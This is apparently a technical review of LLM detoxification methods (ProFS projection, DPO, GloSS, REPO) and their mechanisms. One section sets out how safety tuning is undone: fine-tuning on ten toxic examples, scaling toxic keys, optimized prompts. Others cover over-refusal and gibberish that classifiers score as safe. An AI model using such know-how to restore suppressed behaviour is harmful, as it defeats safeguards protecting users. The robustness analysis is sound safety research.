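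Training moves $W$ against this gradient, which makes the toxic text less likely and the clean text more likely. In their appendix, Uppaal and colleagues put the toxic text in the preferred position, so a training step based on their formula would do the opposite. The slip doesn't affect their gradient experiments, which don't depend on the gradient's sign.

They take the gradient of each log-probability to be $w_y x^\top$. As the previous section showed, the factor model then splits the gradient into four parts, and the toxic directions $B$ appear in only one of them:

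$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^+ f^\top B^\top\right]$$

Uppaal and colleagues therefore interpret the first DPO step as a noisy removal of $B$ from $W$. They reason that a more accurate estimate of $B$ would allow a more thorough removal, and they use ProFS to do this.

This version of the gradient leaves out a term. The full expression is

$$\nabla_W\log\pi_W(y\mid x) = \big(w_y - \bar w(x)\big)x^\top$$

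where $\bar w(x)$ is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Uppaal and colleagues argue that the constants $Z$, which produce this term, cancel between the two texts. They do cancel for the first word after a shared opening, because $x^+$ and $x^-$ are then the same vector. But in that case the two vectors can't differ in toxicity, so the toxic part of the derivation disappears too. For later words the contexts differ and the extra term stays.

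Restoring the softmax normalizer replaces $w^+$ with $w^+ - \bar w(x^+)$, the difference between the toxic word's vector and the model's prediction. The position of $B$ in the expression doesn't change, so the correction doesn't overturn the main idea.

### Reading toxicity and writing it

The position of $B$ matters more. Because $W$ multiplies $x$ from the left, a term that ends in $B^\top$ acts on the input, and $B^\top x$ measures how much of each toxic direction the input contains. In the simplified model, the toxic part of a DPO step therefore reduces how much the matrix promotes toxic words when its input already contains toxic directions.

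ProFS multiplies by $I-P$ on the left, which filters the *output*. Removing the same directions from the input would require $W(I-P)$ instead. Suppose the toxic direction is the first of two axes:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad (I-P)W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W(I-P)=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

For the harmless input (0, 1), the original matrix outputs (2, 4). The output filter changes this to (0, 4), but the input filter leaves it unchanged, including the 2 units of toxicity. For the toxic input (1, 0), the original matrix outputs (1, 3). The output filter changes this to (0, 3), and the input filter changes it to (0, 0).

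Filtering toxic directions from a weight matrix's input would fail in different cases from filtering them from its output. An input filter would miss insults that follow harmless text. It would also stop the matrix from responding to abuse in the input even when the right response is harmless, such as explaining why a phrase is offensive. Uppaal and colleagues find the toxic directions, $B$, on the input side of the gradient and then remove them from the output side of the weights. Their derivation shows that the first DPO step involves these directions, but not that it has the same effect on them as ProFS.

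The structure of a real transformer gives a better argument for filtering the output. A value matrix takes as input a list $h$ of key activations (4,096 in GPT-2 medium) instead of $x$. Each toxic direction has 1,024 entries, so a projection onto these directions can only multiply the value matrix from the left. The gradient at one position in the text has the form $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ measures how the loss changes with the block's output. Near the top of the model, $\delta$ should depend mostly on the output vectors of the words that training is making more or less likely.

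If the internal vectors of toxic text already point partly toward the output vectors of the toxic words that come next, the directions in $B$ will overlap with those output vectors. Filtering the output would then remove much of what DPO works against. The top tokens of ProFS's strongest directions include swearwords, which suggests some overlap, but the factor model doesn't guarantee it.

### How much of the gradient lies in the toxic subspace

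Uppaal and colleagues tested the overlap directly. They computed the first-step DPO gradient $G$ for the value matrix of each layer, using 8, 32 or 128 pairs, and measured

$$\frac{\|P G\|_F}{\|G\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is 1 if the gradient changes the output only along the toxic directions, and 0 if it never does. As a baseline, they put random matrices in place of $G$ and averaged ten draws.

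The overlap was substantial and well above the baseline. It was stronger in later layers and increased with the number of pairs. Uppaal and colleagues interpret the increase as support for their theory that DPO has to average out noise over many pairs.

The random baseline is easy to exceed because it should be only about $\sqrt{2/1024}$, or 0.044, for two directions out of 1,024. The ratio compares lengths, so squaring it gives the share of the gradient's total squared size that lies in the toxic subspace. A ratio of 0.3 would be almost seven times the baseline, but 91% of the squared size would still lie outside that subspace.

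A harder baseline would use pairs that differ in something other than toxicity, such as formal and casual versions of the same harmless message. Gradients in the later layers largely reflect which word comes next, so they might overlap with any direction that strongly promotes particular words. Comparing the toxicity gradient with the third and fourth singular directions, which ProFS leaves in GPT-2, would also help show whether the overlap is specific to toxicity.

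Even a perfect ratio wouldn't mean that the two methods change the weights in the same way, because the ratio ignores which inputs cause the change. In the two-axis example, ProFS removes

$$PW=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{while the gradient might be}\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The ratio for this gradient is 1, even though the two weight changes are perpendicular, since 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. A more direct test would measure the angle between $PW$ and $G$, treating each as one long list of weights. The angle would also show whether the changes point in similar or opposite directions, which the ratio can't show. Swapping every label reverses the DPO step but leaves the projection almost unchanged, so ProFS can't be just a less noisy version of that step.

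### Similar effects layer by layer

The second experiment used a fully trained DPO model. Uppaal and colleagues replaced layers 11 to $L$ of the original GPT-2 medium with the DPO versions, raising $L$ step by step to 24. They then did the same with ProFS edits and tracked the tokens whose probabilities changed most.

Both ProFS and DPO made toxic tokens less likely and frequent tokens more likely, and each extra layer added to the effect. ProFS had a stronger effect in the later layers. The layers' effects were nearly additive for DPO, as described earlier for ProFS.

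The experiment shows that the two methods have similar effects on the output, but any two methods that reduce toxicity should. Both have to lower the probability of toxic words, and much of that probability will likely shift to words that are already common. The additivity is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the effects of any weight changes add up when the changes are small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. Repeating the test with a model fine-tuned on an unrelated topic would show how much of the similarity is specific to detoxification.

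### What happens after the first step

A full DPO run takes many more steps, and the later ones differ from the first. Every pair starts with the same weight in the gradient, 0.5. Once the expression inside $\sigma$ has risen to 2 for a pair, that pair's weight falls to 0.12. Later steps therefore depend more on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. ProFS has no comparable feedback, because it estimates its directions once and does not test the edited model.

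The optimizer also changes the direction of each step. Yang and colleagues trained their DPO models with RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first step, this moves nearly all the weights by the same amount, regardless of gradient size. So even the first update differs from the gradient whose overlap with the toxic subspace Uppaal and colleagues measured, and it may overlap much less. Measuring the overlap for the total weight change from a finished DPO run would be more informative.

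### Trained DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium's weights before and after DPO. Everything they compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The ability to promote insults was therefore still in the weights.

A cosine above 0.99 wouldn't distinguish DPO from projection. Removing two dimensions from a randomly oriented 1,024-dimensional vector leaves a cosine of about 0.999 with the original, so most value vectors would also stay above 0.99 after ProFS. The difference should appear in the few vectors that point strongly along a toxic direction. If a vector had a cosine of 0.5 with a deleted direction, projection would turn it by 30 degrees and leave a cosine of 0.87 with the original, but DPO didn't turn the toxic vectors like this.

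Lee and colleagues generated 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 "challenge" prompts and found that the toxic value vectors had lower average activations after DPO. Each value vector has a key that fires only when the model's running representation is in a certain region of the space, and DPO had shifted the representation out of the regions where the toxic keys fire. They call this shift an offset, and describe DPO as bypassing toxicity instead of removing it.

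At layer 19, for example, the representations moved in a consistent direction, and fewer of them triggered the vector that promotes swearwords and the words "garbage" and "trash".

The offset builds up from tiny changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still add to it because GPT-2's activation function gives a small negative number when a key doesn't match. Suppose an inactive neuron (one key and its value vector) has an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves its value vector by −0.02 along the offset direction. The neuron then adds −0.1 × −0.02 = 0.002 in the offset direction, and a thousand such neurons would add 2.

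Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small because DPO penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If they are right, whether the model bypasses the toxic vectors may depend on the training settings as much as on DPO itself, and training with a weaker penalty might alter the vectors directly.

### What the key-scaling test shows

A test of the bypass explanation multiplied seven toxic keys by ten in the DPO model, which has about 98,000 keys. This raised the average toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, almost the same as the original model's 0.453, while perplexity stayed at 23.3.

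This shows that the DPO model can still write toxic text, but it isn't a clean reversal of DPO. Multiplying a key by ten widens the region where it fires, but it also makes the value vector fire many times more strongly wherever the key already matched. The same change might raise the original GPT-2's toxicity well above 0.453, in which case the close match with the original score would be partly luck. Scaling the same keys in the original model would be a useful control, as would scaling seven random keys in the DPO model.

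### Small shifts across all the neurons

Yang and colleagues tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain in GPT-2 medium and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the direction of a linear toxicity classifier. They then ran the original model with those neurons' activations set to their averages in the DPO-tuned model, a method called activation patching.

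Patching these neurons produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. The key-scaling test is compatible with these results, because turning up a few toxic neurons far enough can make a model toxic again even if turning them down was only a small part of how DPO worked.

Most of the effect came from small changes spread across the feed-forward blocks. For each neuron, Yang and colleagues calculated how much DPO had changed its contribution along the classifier's direction:

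$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}}v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot\frac{W_{\text{toxic}}}{\|W_{\text{toxic}}\|}$$

Here $m_i$ is the neuron's average activation, $v_i$ is its value vector and $W_{\text{toxic}}$ is the classifier's direction. Only 52% to 58% of the neurons became less toxic by this measure, and the rest became more toxic. The overall reduction is the net effect of these opposing changes, which mostly cancelled out.

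They sorted the neurons that became less toxic into four groups:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | What the neuron was adding | Activation after DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Toxicity | Lower | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Restraint | Lower | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Restraint | Higher | 3.2% | 24.6% |
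| Away from toxicity | Negative | Toxicity | Higher | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Neurons in the last group have vectors that point away from toxicity, but a negative activation reverses that direction, so these neurons promote insults when their keys *don't* match. The groups with negative activations are much larger in GPT-2 because 87% of its neurons have negative activations on average, compared with about half in the other models.

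Choosing neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ guarantees the pattern in the "Activation after DPO" column. The value vectors barely changed, so a neuron that points toward toxicity can only become less toxic if its activation falls, and one that points away can only do so if its activation rises. Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with toxicity and the change in its activation, and they describe the shifts as largely random.

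The patching results are better evidence because they show the effect on the text. The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify. The last row is for a separate edit that doesn't use the DPO model.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
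| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Only the neurons that became more toxic patched | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |
| Activations changed by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

Patching all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two models. Patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model. In GPT-2, however, it also raised perplexity above 400, so that model's toxicity score of 0.853 comes from badly damaged text.

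Yang and colleagues' measurements are weaker in the earlier layers because they labelled the neurons in every layer using a classifier trained on the final layer. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained a separate toxicity classifier at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the directions from most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. An early neuron labelled toxic using the final layer's direction may therefore not count as toxic under its own layer's direction. ProFS avoids this problem by estimating a new subspace for each layer.

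### Why 1% changes are enough

The edit in the last row of the table reproduces DPO's effect without training the language model. Yang and colleagues selected the 55% of neurons that ranked highest by similarity to the toxicity direction within each combination of alignment and activation sign. They used a 1% change for each neuron, weakening those that added toxicity and strengthening those that reduced it. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and produced lower scores than DPO in the other three models.

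Changes this small can have a large effect because the neurons' contributions to toxicity nearly cancel. Suppose some neurons add 100 units of toxicity and others remove 95, for a net toxicity of 5. If the edit lowers the first total by 1% and raises the second by 1%, they become 99 and 95.95, and the net toxicity falls by 39%, to 3.05.

In the same example, if projection removes the toxic direction entirely from the neurons' value vectors, the 100 and the 95 both become 0. The net is then 0 too, and projection can't take it any lower. If attention and the unedited layers contribute 4 more units, those 4 remain. Shifting the activations by 10% instead would leave 90 units of toxicity against 104.5 of restraint, a net of −14.5, which more than cancels the other 4. This may be one reason well-trained DPO has reduced toxicity by a larger percentage than ProFS in GPT-2 medium.

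Like the ten-word version described earlier, this edit harms the model's output in a way that perplexity doesn't show. The edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real ones than the DPO models' did (0.196 versus 0.221 in Llama, and 0.183 versus 0.195 in GPT-2). Changing more neurons lowered toxicity further but usually reduced this overlap too.

Yang and colleagues also tried describing toxicity as a subspace instead of a single direction, which is closer to what ProFS does. They ran SVD on 128 toxic value vectors from GPT-2 medium and kept the top three directions. In 74.7% of the neurons, the value vector pointed toward toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. After DPO, 74.3% of the neurons had become less toxic along one direction and more toxic along another. They concluded that a subspace made it impossible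 to sort neurons into coherent groups.

Both figures are almost exactly what we would expect by chance, since three independent coin tosses give a mixture of heads and tails 75% of the time. So they are not evidence that DPO lowers a typical neuron's output along all the toxic directions together. Projection, by contrast, sets every edited value vector to zero along each direction it deletes.

### Can someone bring the toxicity back?

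If DPO only bypasses toxicity, removing the offset or reactivating the toxic neurons should make the model toxic again. Both interventions should work less well after a method has deleted the toxic directions, because the weights they reactivate no longer contain that information. Lee and colleagues ended their study by asking whether eliminating toxic regions would be more robust than avoiding them.

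*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tests DPO against REPO, a method that trains a model to erase toxicity from its internal vectors. REPO adds a small classifier trained to distinguish toxic continuations from clean ones using each token's vector. Training adjusts the language model until the classifier can't distinguish them, while a second loss term keeps the language model's predictions on clean text close to the original model's.

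They then tried to restore the toxicity in four ways. The first two were fine-tuning each model on 10 toxic examples and fine-tuning it on 1,000 clean ones. The third was estimating the average shift that detoxification had caused in each layer and projecting it out as the model ran. The fourth was searching for text that, when added to the prompt, would make the model's internal vectors resemble the original model's. The table shows toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts*, scored with Perspective.

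| | DPO, GPT-2 medium | REPO, GPT-2 medium | DPO, Gemma-2B | REPO, Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| Average shift projected out | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |
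| Optimized prompt | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |

Fine-tuning GPT-2 medium on ten toxic examples restored 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed, compared with 29% for REPO. In Gemma-2B, fine-tuning the DPO model on clean text restored as much toxicity as fine-tuning it on toxic text, so further training of any kind may account for some of the restored toxicity.

Under the simplest version of the bypass explanation, DPO works mainly by adding one constant offset, so projecting out that offset should restore most of the toxicity DPO removed. It restored only 31% in GPT-2 medium and 2% in Gemma-2B. The shift may vary between prompts, or part of the reduction may come from changes that an average doesn't capture. Erasure did no better than DPO on this test in GPT-2 medium, where projecting out the shift restored 33% of the toxicity that REPO had removed.

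Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also found that REPO, DPO and a related method all changed activations most in the neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity. REPO made much larger changes than the other two in the neurons closest to the toxic direction. This supports their claim that REPO edits the source of toxicity more directly. But REPO still relies on gradient training, and they didn't test ProFS, so their results don't show how ProFS changes the model.

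After ProFS, scaling up the toxic keys should restore less toxicity than it did after DPO, because the value vectors they trigger have lost their component along the deleted directions. It could still restore some, since ProFS deletes only two directions per layer in GPT-2 medium and a value vector may also promote insults along other directions. Projecting out the average shift should restore little or nothing, because in the edited layers that shift should point largely along the toxic directions, which ProFS has already removed. To restore the toxicity, someone would have to add the missing component back.

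The effect of fine-tuning is harder to predict. Training could make the model produce insults again without recovering the exact components that the edit deleted. A rank-2 LoRA on each edited matrix in GPT-2 medium would have enough capacity to write along the deleted directions again, and training could also change attention and the lower layers. Deletion may therefore protect against someone reactivating what is already in the weights but give little protection against a few minutes of training on ten toxic examples.

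## Do the gains hold on other models and in independent comparisons?

Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS on GPT-2 medium and on four larger models released between 2021 and 2023. *GloSS over Toxicity* introduced a rival projection method, GloSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), and *Projecting Out the Malice* revised it. Its developers ran the widest test on newer models. In their tests on six models, ProFS and GloSS both reduced toxicity on all six, and GloSS always had the lower score. ProFS beat DPO less consistently than it did in Uppaal and colleagues' tests.

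### The case for one subspace across all layers

The GloSS team object to estimating a separate subspace for each layer, as ProFS does. The problem they found in Qwen3-0.6B also appears in GPT-2 medium. The strongest direction at layer 14 promoted swearwords, but the strongest at layer 22 promoted single letters, and the strongest at layer 23 promoted "and" and "the". Layers are numbered from 0, so 22 and 23 are the last two, and ProFS edits both.

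However, these may not be the directions that ProFS finds there. *GloSS over Toxicity* reports running SVD on the average output of each feed-forward block, whereas ProFS uses the layer's vector at the last token. Centering should also have removed a direction for "and" and "the", so it seems to have worked poorly on the paper's vectors.

To show that layers share toxic directions, they averaged each layer's vectors over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and translated the result into tokens. The top tokens changed to swearwords at both the first layer and the last. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees this. If $E$ is the matrix of stored token vectors, $x$ the average vector and $d$ the toxic direction, then

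$$E(x+100d) = Ex + 100\,Ed$$

With a large enough multiplier, the second term determines the top tokens, regardless of which layer $x$ comes from. A direction that promoted non-toxic words, such as the names of vegetables, would therefore pass the same test.

The angles between directions are better evidence. The strongest directions at layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 medium were almost parallel, and so were those at layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B. The directions at other pairs of layers were much less similar. Toxicity therefore seems to have several directions, some of which recur across a range of middle and upper layers.

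### How GloSS builds its subspace

The revised method has five steps:

1. At each layer, find the strongest few directions by SVD, as in ProFS, and keep them as candidates.
2. Translate each candidate into tokens. Its score is the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the candidates that score above a threshold, which is the average score plus one or two standard deviations.
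4. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on those candidates, and keep enough components to account for 75% or 80% of their variation. These components span the global subspace.
5. Project this one subspace out of the MLP value matrix in every layer from a chosen starting layer upward.

Suppose eight of ten candidates score 0 and the other two score 0.5. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so a threshold one standard deviation above the average is 0.3, and both candidates that scored 0.5 stay. In the six models, the final subspace had 5 to 14 dimensions, less than 0.5% of the model's internal space.

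The scoring step checks only one end of each direction. SVD can return either $v$ or $-v$, so a toxic direction may have its swearwords at the unchecked end and score zero. This probably matters little when neighbouring layers contain nearly the same direction, since at least one copy is likely to have its swearwords at the checked end. But GloSS could miss a toxic direction that appears at only one layer. Scoring both ends would fix this.

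Step 4 also needs care because ordinary PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs. The candidates that pass step 3 all have their swearwords at the same end, so if they are nearly parallel, the subtraction would remove the direction they share. The team presumably skipped it, since their final subspaces do contain swearword directions.

### Results on six models

The GloSS team compared the two projection methods, which used 500 pairs each, with DPO and supervised safety fine-tuning (SSFT), which used 2,000 each. SSFT is ordinary fine-tuning on safe examples. Each cell below gives the average Detoxify score on the "challenge" prompts, followed by perplexity on WikiText.

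| | Original | SSFT | DPO | ProFS | GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 / 11.85 | 0.441 / 12.83 | 0.368 / 12.85 | 0.277 / 14.67 | 0.262 / 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.60 | 0.415 / 10.73 | 0.392 / 11.28 | 0.317 / 12.47 | 0.253 / 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.67 | 0.416 / 9.53 | 0.292 / 9.92 | 0.227 / 10.75 | 0.214 / 10.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 9.71 | 0.368 / 10.88 | 0.275 / 10.71 | 0.296 / 11.59 | 0.245 / 11.16 |
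| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 / 15.76 | 0.387 / 15.86 | 0.291 / 15.16 | 0.231 / 18.76 | 0.228 / 17.37 |
| GPT-J | 0.453 / 13.24 | 0.429 / 13.18 | 0.367 / 13.96 | 0.374 / 14.53 | 0.283 / 14.27 |

GloSS reduced toxicity by 38% to 54%, and it raised perplexity less than ProFS did in every model. On three of the models, though, its toxicity score is only 0.003 to 0.015 lower than that of ProFS. The results have no error bars. If the scores of individual texts have a standard deviation of about 0.4, the average over 1,199 prompts has a standard error of about 0.012, so these three gaps could easily be noise. The gaps for Qwen3-8B, Llama and GPT-J are larger and less likely to be noise.

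They also tested the methods on about 1,500 English prompts from PolyglotoxicityPrompts, a newer collection with longer prompts. GloSS again beat ProFS on all six models. The gap was wide on Qwen3-8B, where GloSS lowered toxicity from 0.614 to 0.134 and ProFS lowered it to 0.388.

GloSS substantially outperformed DPO, with lower toxicity in all 12 comparisons (six models and two sets of prompts). ProFS had higher toxicity than DPO in four of the 12, although the team say that both projection methods substantially outperform DPO. DPO also had lower perplexity than either projection method on every model, even though the team trained it with much the same settings that may have held it back in the ProFS paper.

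Self-Examination, which doesn't edit the model's weights, did nearly as well as GloSS. The model judges its own response, tries again up to three times if the response seems harmful, and refuses to answer if the retries also seem harmful. Self-Examination had lower toxicity than GloSS in three of the 12 comparisons and left perplexity almost unchanged. But a refusal counts as non-toxic, and the extra checks slow the model down.

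### Where the improvement comes from

The team attribute GloSS's advantage to the global subspace. Their own ablation suggests that the word list matters more. When they skipped the scoring step but still built one subspace for all layers, toxicity on the "challenge" prompts was higher than with ProFS in four of the six models:

| | ProFS | GloSS without scoring | GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.262 |
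| Qwen3-8B | 0.317 | 0.298 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.227 | 0.248 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.231 | 0.267 | 0.228 |
| GPT-J | 0.374 | 0.304 | 0.283 |

The missing test is a version of ProFS that uses the word list. It would keep a separate subspace for each layer but delete only the directions that promote listed words. If it performed as well as GloSS, the case for a global subspace would be much weaker.

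Another control deleted a random subspace of the same size. Toxicity barely changed (0.462 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.452 originally), so the choice of directions matters. But the random edit raised perplexity more than GloSS did in all six models. Eight random directions out of 4,096 should contain only about 0.2% of a typical vector's squared length, yet deleting them from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity from 10.60 to 13.83. This is possibly because these models' internal vectors have a few extremely large entries, and even a small projection spreads part of them into other dimensions. Much of the damage from projection may therefore be unrelated to toxicity.

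### More pairs for wider models

Fifty pairs were nearly enough for ProFS on GPT-2 medium, but for GloSS on the six larger models they gave only 12% to 24% of the toxicity reduction from 500 pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the toxicity score fell from 0.452 to 0.428 with 50 pairs, 0.326 with 200 and 0.253 with 500. Using 2,000 pairs made almost no further difference.

The noise bound for ProFS predicts something like this. It depends on the number of dimensions divided by the number of pairs, so a model with 4,096 dimensions should need about 200 pairs to match the accuracy GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 dimensions, gets from 50. In the three models with 4,096 dimensions, 200 pairs gave 63% to 81% of the reduction that 500 pairs gave. The two methods differ, so the agreement could be partly luck, but 50 pairs may not be enough for a model of this size.

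### The risk of choosing directions by a word list

The word list makes the edit more precise for swearing but works less well for hostility without swearwords. A direction that promotes words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant", as one of GPT-2 medium's value vectors does, would probably score close to zero, and GloSS would leave it in the model. The benchmark may not reveal the omission, because toxicity detectors are also worse at detecting this kind of hostility.

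The list can also let harmless vocabulary into the subspace, because a direction needs only some of its top tokens on the list to pass. In GPT-J, the strongest direction in the final subspace promotes "albums" and "peaked" along with swearwords, and the second promotes "males", "Females" and "Sex". In Llama 3.1, the second promotes "male" and "female" along with a word for rape. GloSS removes each direction as a whole, so it can't remove the abusive words and keep the ordinary words for men and women.

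*Projecting Out the Malice* notes that a classifier or a measure of implicit bias could replace the word list. Either might catch more kinds of hostility, but a classifier would add its own mistakes.

### Other researchers' tests of ProFS

The GloSS results are an outside test of ProFS, but the team that ran it has a competing method. So do Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), who tested ProFS on GPT-2 medium, GPT-J, Mistral 7B and a fine-tuned Mistral in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*. They used the edited models that Uppaal and colleagues had released, so they checked the measurements but not whether someone else can reproduce the edit from the published instructions.

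Their own method uses gradients to find toxic directions and removes them from the final representation as the model runs. They report it lowers the toxicity of existing detoxification systems by 8% to 20%. If that holds for ProFS, some toxicity remains after the ProFS edit and can still be removed at the last layer, which is consistent with ProFS not editing attention or the lower layers.

Singh and colleagues multiply the final vector by $I-\beta P$, where $\beta$ sets the filter's strength, and then by the output matrix $W_0$. As with ProFS, a developer could build this filter into the weights by storing $W_0(I-\beta P)$ as the new output matrix. If the model uses one matrix for both input and output, the developer would first have to make a separate copy for the output.

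Outside tests of ProFS also score different amounts of text. Singh and colleagues score 20 tokens per prompt and the GloSS team scores 10, and both say they are following Uppaal and colleagues. A longer continuation is more likely to contain something toxic, so the two teams' scores aren't directly comparable.

*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model that rewrites toxic text with what it describes as a simplified approximation of ProFS. Both reduced toxicity. Because the comparison didn't use the original method, the result is weak evidence of how well ProFS itself works.

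### What the systematic study tested instead

The most systematic outside comparison of training-free methods, by Si and colleagues, doesn't include ProFS because it left out weight editing. They used chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to test prompting, activation editing and changes to how the model picks its next word.

The table shows some of the results for Mistral. SAGE prompts the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering, and Goal Prioritization prompts it to put safety first and includes examples. CAA adds a steering vector to the model's internal representation. SEA is the method in the study most similar to ProFS. It also computes a projection from pairs of good and bad examples, but applies it to activations rather than weights, and the version in the table aims to reduce social bias.

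| | Refuses harmful requests | Truthfulness test | Bias test | Answer quality | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 48.7% | 86.7% | 8.2 | 55.6% | 9% |
| SAGE | 100% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 9.1 | 26.1% | 100% |
| Goal Prioritization | 99% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 8.9 | 32.8% | 38% |
| CAA, for refusal | 75% | 45.0% | 80.2% | 5.6 | 55.6% | 19% |
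| SEA, for bias | 51% | 41.9% | 89.3% | 5.1 | 56.5% | 4% |

Higher scores are better except in the last column. Prompting made the model safer but less accurate on the bias and knowledge tests. SEA improved the bias score but made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. No method or combination improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. The ProFS paper doesn't include these tests of truthfulness, bias or excessive refusal, so it doesn't show whether ProFS has similar side effects.

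SAGE's 100% refusal rate on harmless requests is probably misleading. Si and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list that includes "harmful" and "illegal", words that would naturally appear in a safety judgment. SAGE also scored 9.1 for answer quality, which would be unlikely if it had refused everything.

SEA's results on Llama 3.1 are the study's most useful warning for projection methods. On the 8B model, the bias edit lowered answer quality from 7.5 to 1.0, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose slightly from 45.4% to 46.5%. On the 70B model, answer quality fell from 9.0 to 1.8, while MMLU accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.2%. A model can evidently still choose between given answers after losing the ability to write useful ones. The seven zero-shot tasks in the ProFS paper would be similarly poor at detecting this failure.

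Si and colleagues conclude that SEA needs tuning for each model, because settings that worked tolerably on Llama 2 and Mistral failed on Llama 3.1. ProFS users also have to choose which layers to edit and how many directions to remove, so ProFS probably needs retuning for each new model too.

### When broken text counts as clean text

Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so Si and colleagues would count it as complying with a harmful request. A toxicity or safety classifier would usually make the opposite mistake and count it as a success.

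In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this second mistake pseudo-detoxification. They tested two editing methods, DINM and FT-M, on six models with seven or eight billion parameters each. DINM compares the model's internal vectors for safe and unsafe responses to find a region of the model, then edits the weights there. FT-M trains the model to give a safe response to a particular attack. The attacks were prompts meant to make a model answer harmful questions, such as how to hack a cash machine, so the experiments concern dangerous instructions more than abusive language.

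They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each response was safe, and a separate detector to catch severe repetition. The detector flags text dominated by one token, phrases that recur throughout, and loops at the end. One of their example responses just repeats the word "Car", which is neither unsafe nor a refusal.

With a high learning rate and ten editing steps, DINM removed nearly all the unsafe responses on 50 test items, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B then produced almost only repetitive text. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition. Stronger edits generally gave fewer unsafe responses and more repetitive ones, so tuning the settings by safety score alone would tend to select a model that repeats itself.

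Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. For example, if an edit reduced unsafe responses from 45 in 100 to 10 but raised repetitive ones from 5 to 30, total failures would fall only from 50 to 40, even though the unsafe rate would fall by 78%.

They also used DINM to edit ten unsafe behaviours in each model, one after another. Failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. In three other models, repetition rose substantially as the edits accumulated, and in Ministral the edits seemed to interfere with each other. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

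Dong and colleagues tested neither projection nor negation, so their failure rates don't apply to either family of methods. They mention Extraction-before-Subtraction but leave it out of their tests. Their way of counting failures would work for both families, however, and the GloSS experiments include a measure that gives partial evidence about failures for projection.

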